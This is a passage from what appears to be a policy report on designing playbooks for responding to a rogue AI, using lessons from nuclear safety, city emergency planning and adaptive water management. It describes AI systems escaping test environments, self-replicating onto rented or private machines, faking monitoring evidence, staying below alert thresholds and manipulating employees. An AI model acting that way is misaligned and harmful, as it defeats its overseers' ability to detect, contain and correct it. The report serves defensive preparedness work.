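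Most of these plans treat loss of control as a different kind of event from an attack by people. There is good reason to separate them, because deterrence and arrest work on people but probably not on a rogue AI. However, RAND's players could not tell them apart in the first turn, and the victims of a real attack might not either. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because a capability threshold applies whether the culprit turns out to be a person or a machine.

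The published plans also generally rely on someone being able to reach the machines running the AI. That is a reasonable assumption for a developer testing its own model, but a weaker one once an AI has spread. Gruetzemacher warns that authorities would have to check whether it holds, because a sophisticated system might be running on consumer devices.

Plans that grade incidents by severity also assume that responders can tell early how serious an incident is. The people who handled the June 27 alert would probably have given it a low score. The officials in the European exercises struggled to decide whether they were in a national crisis even though the attacks were under way.

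The plans differ most on how much the response should depend on the cause. Stix and colleagues recommend the same limits on permissions for misalignment and malfunction, whereas Gruetzemacher prescribes opposite styles of response for hostility and accident. His approach should produce a better response when the diagnosis is right, but it also makes a wrong diagnosis more damaging.

The plans also differ on when a response should begin. A capability threshold can trigger one before anything has gone wrong, an indicator of strange behavior while it is going wrong, and a damage threshold only after people have been harmed. Each trigger misses some cases. For example, a capability test would not reveal that a familiar model had left its test environment, and a behavioral alert would do little about a model that was following a terrorist's orders.

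Gruetzemacher thinks no response would work against some losses of control, while Vermeer looked for ways to stop a rogue AI even on a global scale. Officials probably could not tell which kind of crisis they faced, so they might have to decide whether to shut down networks or power without knowing if that could still help.

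## Writing a rogue AI playbook that works when the forecast is wrong

A playbook can still help officials who don't know what kind of AI crisis they face, if its first steps work whatever the cause and it requires responders to check their diagnosis before taking steps that depend on it.

An AI developer might write a playbook for a model that rents cloud servers and copies itself to them, then face a quite different threat. Planners in nuclear power, city emergency services, water management and the military have developed features that would make such a playbook depend less on its forecast, but nobody has tested those features together against a rogue AI.

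### Triggers based on effects

Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which procedure to follow. Even when they got the cause right, the procedures gave little help if the necessary equipment was broken (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry wrote procedures based on symptoms. Workers who see that the reactor is losing cooling water can start replacing it without knowing which pipe has broken.

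The developer's playbook could likewise be triggered by an observation, such as a test server connecting to the internet or an agent using a password that nobody gave it, instead of a conclusion such as "a model has escaped". With such a trigger, OpenAI's staff would have had instructions to pause the hacking test on June 27, because its supposedly isolated agents were reaching other parts of the network.

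This approach can fail because different causes sometimes produce the same symptoms. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written for the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, warns that similar symptoms could confuse operators and lead to an ineffective response. It recommends working through possible accidents in advance to find where this could happen. In the AI case, a rogue model, a human intruder and a badly designed test could all cause the same alert. Pausing the agent makes sense for all three, but the next steps differ, so responders still need to diagnose the cause after the pause.

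### Planning by place

Düsseldorf's old town has narrow lanes, about 300 bars and restaurants, and crowds that often block ambulances. After problems during several incidents there, the city's fire department, police and public order office wrote a joint plan, which has been in force since 2013. It sets out responses by location rather than by type of incident. On one street, for example, emergency vehicles use one approach route for house numbers 1 to 25 and another for 30 to 57. When the police report very dense crowds, ambulances stop at the edge and crews carry patients out to numbered transfer points.

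A caller usually knows where an emergency is before anyone knows what it is, so crews can set off along the right route at once. After arriving, the commander decides what else to do, and can use any or none of the marked assembly areas, cordons and first-aid posts. Police from other cities need only the map to understand an instruction such as "go to 17".

Researchers followed the city's emergency services for 14 months in 2014 and 2015. The fire department's figures suggested that response times had fallen by several minutes, but no one compared them with times in a similar district that lacked such a plan. The researchers thought the method suited crowded, complicated places such as airports and city centers, and that scenarios were still useful for predictable hazards such as floods and unexploded bombs. They also found that the method demands more of commanders, who have to judge each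 situation themselves.

For the AI developer, the places would be systems: its research network, its public service, each cloud company it uses and each payment processor. A page for each would list who can disconnect it, how long that takes, where the logs are and which services would stop. These pages would cover the tasks common to different threats and form the base of the playbook. Instructions for a particular threat, such as how to recognize a stolen copy of the model on a rented server, would go in an annex.

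Unlike streets, a company's servers change every week. OpenAI was still finding versions of its model more than a week after it began shutting them down. A map of systems therefore needs constant updating, preferably by software, and responders need a copy that the model can't read.

A general plan can leave the hazard open and still be specific about the response, as the Düsseldorf plan does, down to building numbers. But a general plan may also be empty, like the Welsh risk register's "disruption event". A useful test is whether each line names a person, a resource and a time limit, and whether anyone has tried it. Even then, some capabilities, such as a coronavirus test, have to be built for a particular kind of threat, and no list of common tasks would have given Britain one.

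### Assumption checks with deadlines

Any plan contains dozens of assumptions, most of them safe or unimportant. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method developed in a military setting for finding the dangerous ones. Planners look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan depends on them, and vulnerable to events. For each, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption has failed or become very weak. An assumption check applies the same idea to a response plan.

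Dewar also distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail. The developer's playbook assumes, for instance, that a cloud company will suspend an account quickly when asked. Signing an agreement with the company beforehand would be a shaping action, and preparing the papers for an emergency court order would be a hedging action.

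A signpost is of little use unless planners know what to do when they reach it. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) therefore plan the next move in advance. They estimate each action's tipping point, the point at which it will no longer meet the plan's objectives, and identify the actions that could replace it. They draw the result like a subway map, with a line for each action and stations where planners can switch to another. In their illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Switching to action B would meet the targets for only about five more years, whereas action C would meet them through the century in every scenario but one.

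They tried the method on water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years and that improvements might add another 10. They also found that some choices would rule out later ones. If the government dealt with rising seas by installing huge pumps and keeping a major lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by raising the lake.

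Responders to a rogue AI may have only hours to change course, whereas water managers have decades. Each action in a rogue AI playbook therefore needs a check, a deadline and a next step. One line might read: "Ask the cloud company to suspend the accounts. If the model is still active 30 minutes later, assume it has copies elsewhere and go to step 4." The deadline limits how long a false start can last, which mattered a lot in the worm model, so it should be much shorter than the time the threat takes to double.

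An AI system might fake the evidence that a check relies on. Guidance on AI agents that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommends comparing several independent monitors and keeping agents from writing to logs. If a model stays active after it is suspended, the plan was wrong to assume that suspension would stop it. That assumption may be wrong even if accurate evidence shows no activity because, as Gruetzemacher warns, a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on other devices.

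There is little evidence that these planning methods work. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions about the Rhine and offered the case mainly as an illustration. They also quoted a warning by Dewar and his co-authors that following a single plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

### Reversible actions first

Responders who may have the wrong diagnosis should start with actions they can undo. For example, they should pause a rented server, which they can examine or restart later, before considering deletion, which may destroy the only record of where else the model went. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying what AI agents do by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a developer could classify its responders' actions the same way.

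Some actions are easy to reverse but reveal information that responders can't take back. CISA (2020) lists common mistakes in responding to intruders, drawn from a joint advisory by five countries. Acting on the affected systems too early may alert the intruder, who can then change tactics. Blocking the intruder's servers can stop defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing, and resetting passwords may achieve little because the intruder probably has others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), summarizing the same advisory, puts collecting logs and other data first, followed by measures that don't tip off the intruder.

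That advice conflicts with the American practices of October 2026, which emphasize stopping an agent quickly. The better choice depends mostly on how fast the harm is growing. An hour spent quietly collecting evidence does little harm if the threat doubles every day, but a lot if it doubles every hour. A developer can avoid part of the conflict by continuously copying its logs to storage its models can't reach, so responders don't have to delay stopping the agent to save evidence. Responders should also try to cut off all of the agent's access at once, because a partial cutoff warns it without stopping it.

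### Authority with a purpose and a limit

An instruction to suspend one account is useless once the model has moved to another. It would be better to tell responders to stop the model from making more copies, and to let them take any action on the company's research network that they can undo within a day. They could then improvise toward a clear goal, much as California firefighters could change tactics within their commander's aims.

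The limits on authority can be as mistaken as the forecast, though. Authority over the research network doesn't help when copies of the AI are on someone else's servers, so the playbook should also name a person who can deal with outside companies and another who can extend the limits. Lawyers should check these powers in advance to avoid a mistake like the one that made part of New Zealand's first lockdown unlawful.

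A more serious objection is that people may abuse broad discretion. An official could use an emergency power over networks to silence critics, and a company could call an embarrassing leak an AI incident to keep others from investigating it. Abuse would be harder if powers expired after a set time, every use was recorded, and renewal required someone who did not make the original decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance already recommends expiry timers and recorded chains of permission when AI agents delegate authority, and there is no obvious reason to require less of people who use emergency powers.

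Such safeguards are weak if one person controls both the decision and its renewal. Powers that affect the public should therefore come from legislation and be open to challenge in court, not from a playbook that a company or agency writes for itself. But very tight limits can encourage deception, as when Masao Yoshida pretended to stop pumping seawater at Fukushima. A rule that lets people exceed a limit in an emergency, provided they report it at once, might make deception less tempting.

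### A team that doubts the diagnosis

People tend to defend a diagnosis they have acted on, so a small team with no other role in the response could look for reasons to doubt it. Every few hours, the team would write down the best alternative explanation, the evidence that would show which explanation is right, and any current action that would do harm if the alternative were true. In RAND's exercise, such a team might have asked what would happen if the United States prepared to fight China and the culprit turned out to be a rogue AI.

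Outsiders are often good at spotting assumptions that planners have missed. Dewar suggests showing them a list of load-bearing assumptions and saying these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add any that seem obvious. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on the economic boom to continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, which shows that planners still need time to revise a plan after someone finds a bad assumption in it.

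Commanders may come to treat the team as a formality. To prevent this, the playbook could require them to answer the team's objections in writing before any irreversible step, except when lives are in immediate danger. Another problem is that the team and the response will both need the few people who understand the model.

The suspect model could also mislead the doubters. In one of Wasil and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an AI system wins employees' trust with useful scientific ideas and helps its allies argue against more cautious coworkers. The team should therefore not rely on that model, or closely related models, to analyze the evidence. In the same scenario, worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies. The hotline could also give a doubting team information that managers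 had not passed on.

### Exercises that change the threat midway

Dewar creates scenarios by supposing that a load-bearing assumption has failed, and exercise organizers could do the same. Participants might first face copies of the AI running on rented servers, get the accounts suspended, and then see the activity continue because members of the public are running copies at home. Unlike RAND's organizers, these organizers would not reveal the reason, and would measure how long participants took to notice it.

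If the threat changes in every exercise, people may learn to abandon a good plan as soon as something unexpected happens, so some exercises should match the forecast. The changes should also vary in kind, since the pilots who benefited from varied practice showed no clear gain on an unrelated failure. Staff can also practice parts of the plan during ordinary work. Düsseldorf's police intended to use parts of the plan for the old town at small events such as the Christmas market, and an AI developer could use its isolation procedure whenever an ordinary agent malfunctions.

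### Expiry dates

Patrick Vallance suggested that preparedness documents should carry an expiry date, which is harder to apply than it sounds because the parts of a plan go out of date at different speeds. In a playbook for rogue AI, a phone number may be out of date within months, and an assumption about what models can't do may become false as soon as the developer trains a better one. Haasnoot and colleagues give each action a "sell-by date" that depends on how conditions develop, and they think a rough range is good enough. A playbook could expire on a fixed date or when a stronger model arrives, whichever comes first.

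If a playbook expires before anyone has written a replacement, responders can end up with no plan. It would be safer to keep the old version in use, with a prominent warning, and to make a named executive explain the delay. Renewal can also become a formality, like the "refresh" that British officials planned for the influenza strategy.

Emergency measures need expiry dates too, but they should not all lapse the same way. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. A restriction on public networks harms people every day, so it should end unless somebody renews it, but a suspect model should stay paused until somebody shows it is safe to restart.

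### Automatic first steps

Checking assumptions and having teams question the plan may be too slow, because an AI system may act faster than people can reassess. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. If a threat doubles every ten minutes, it grows eightfold during a 30-minute review.

Nuclear engineers deal with a similar problem by having automatic systems act first. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, says plants should show that these systems can handle a fast fault for a time without human help. If people then have to act, they should have enough time to detect and diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. NRC's *Item B-17*, which describes American work on this question, notes that operators of some reactors had to switch the emergency cooling over by hand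 after a leak, and that the time they had depended on the size of the break.

The British guidance also lets staff start a safety system but not cancel a correct automatic action. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators in effect canceled it by cutting it back, because misleading instrument readings made them think the reactor had too much water.

In the AI developer's version, software would respond to a trigger by pausing the agent, saving its memory and logs, cutting its outside connections and paging two people. They would have a deadline for choosing the next step, and the agent would stay paused in the meantime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly recommend automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly and having a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. In the first few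 minutes nobody may know whether they face an accident or a hostile AI, so the automatic steps should make sense in both cases.

Automation is riskier here than in a reactor, where stopping the chain reaction is almost always the safe choice. A hospital that depends on an agent for scheduling would need a simpler backup that staff could run themselves. An attacker might set off the trigger to cause an outage, and a capable model might learn where the thresholds are and stay below them. Automatic steps also work only on machines that somebody has prepared. If copies are already running on thousands of private computers, the objection about speed is largely right, and there may be no good substitute for having prevented their release.

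### Five actions against four threats

The developer's original playbook for copies on rented servers contains five actions: suspend accounts, revoke credentials, preserve evidence, warn others and restrict networks. The table rates how well they would work against that threat and three others. In the first alternative, the model is open for anyone to download, and people willingly run copies on their own computers. In the second, an agent misbehaves inside the developer's systems but has not left them. In the third, an AI system slowly gains money and influence by lawful means, such as trading, running businesses and paying lobbyists. The ratings are this report's judgment and do not come from any test.

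| Action | Copies on rented servers | Copies that people willingly host | Misconduct inside the developer | Lawful gain of money and influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Helps: stops copies the cloud company can find | Does little: hosts use their own machines | Helps, unless it locks out investigators | Harms: cuts off lawful customers |
| Revoke credentials | Helps, if done all at once | Does nothing: hosts provide the access | Helps: limits what the agent can reach | Does nothing: its access is legitimate |
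| Preserve evidence | Helps: may show where copies went | Helps a little: most logs are on private machines | Helps, if the agent can't alter the logs | Helps: a pattern may emerge only over months |
| Warn others | Helps: other companies can look for copies | Mixed: protects targets but may attract more hosts | Helps, if the agent can't read the warning | Mixed: alerts regulators, but a false public accusation does harm |
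| Restrict networks | Helps, if the restriction is narrow | Harms: disrupts many households, and copies can run offline | Helps: contains the agent | Harms: interrupts business without ending the AI's contracts |

The playbook would work well against misconduct inside the developer, even though nobody wrote it for that. The three most forceful actions achieve little or do harm when the AI has willing hosts or makes its gains lawfully. Preserving evidence is the only action that helps in every case, which is a good reason to make it automatic. Warnings help in most cases, but the developer has to choose the recipients carefully.

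Some ratings would change with the details. For example, if most of the willing hosts used the same two or three cloud companies, suspending their accounts would be much more effective, at least until the hosts moved to other providers.

One assumption check could distinguish several of these threats. Once the cloud company has suspended the accounts, responders can check where any remaining activity comes from. Traffic from household internet connections suggests willing hosts or hacked home computers, while traffic from the developer's own network suggests that the problem never spread beyond the developer. In either case, responders should learn more before moving on to wider network restrictions.

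The other threats would still need their own annexes. If people are hosting the model willingly, governments might have to persuade them to stop, make hosting it illegal and help likely targets fix their software. These measures all take time, and a developer can't carry out most of them.

The hardest case is an AI system that accumulates money and property lawfully, because nobody would have a reason to open the playbook. No server has been hacked and no account is fraudulent, so a trigger based on harmful effects would never be met. Regulators could instead review at fixed intervals how much money and property AI systems control, and who could take it back. Even then, it would be unclear whether they had found an emergency or a successful business, and a company's incident responders are the wrong people to decide.
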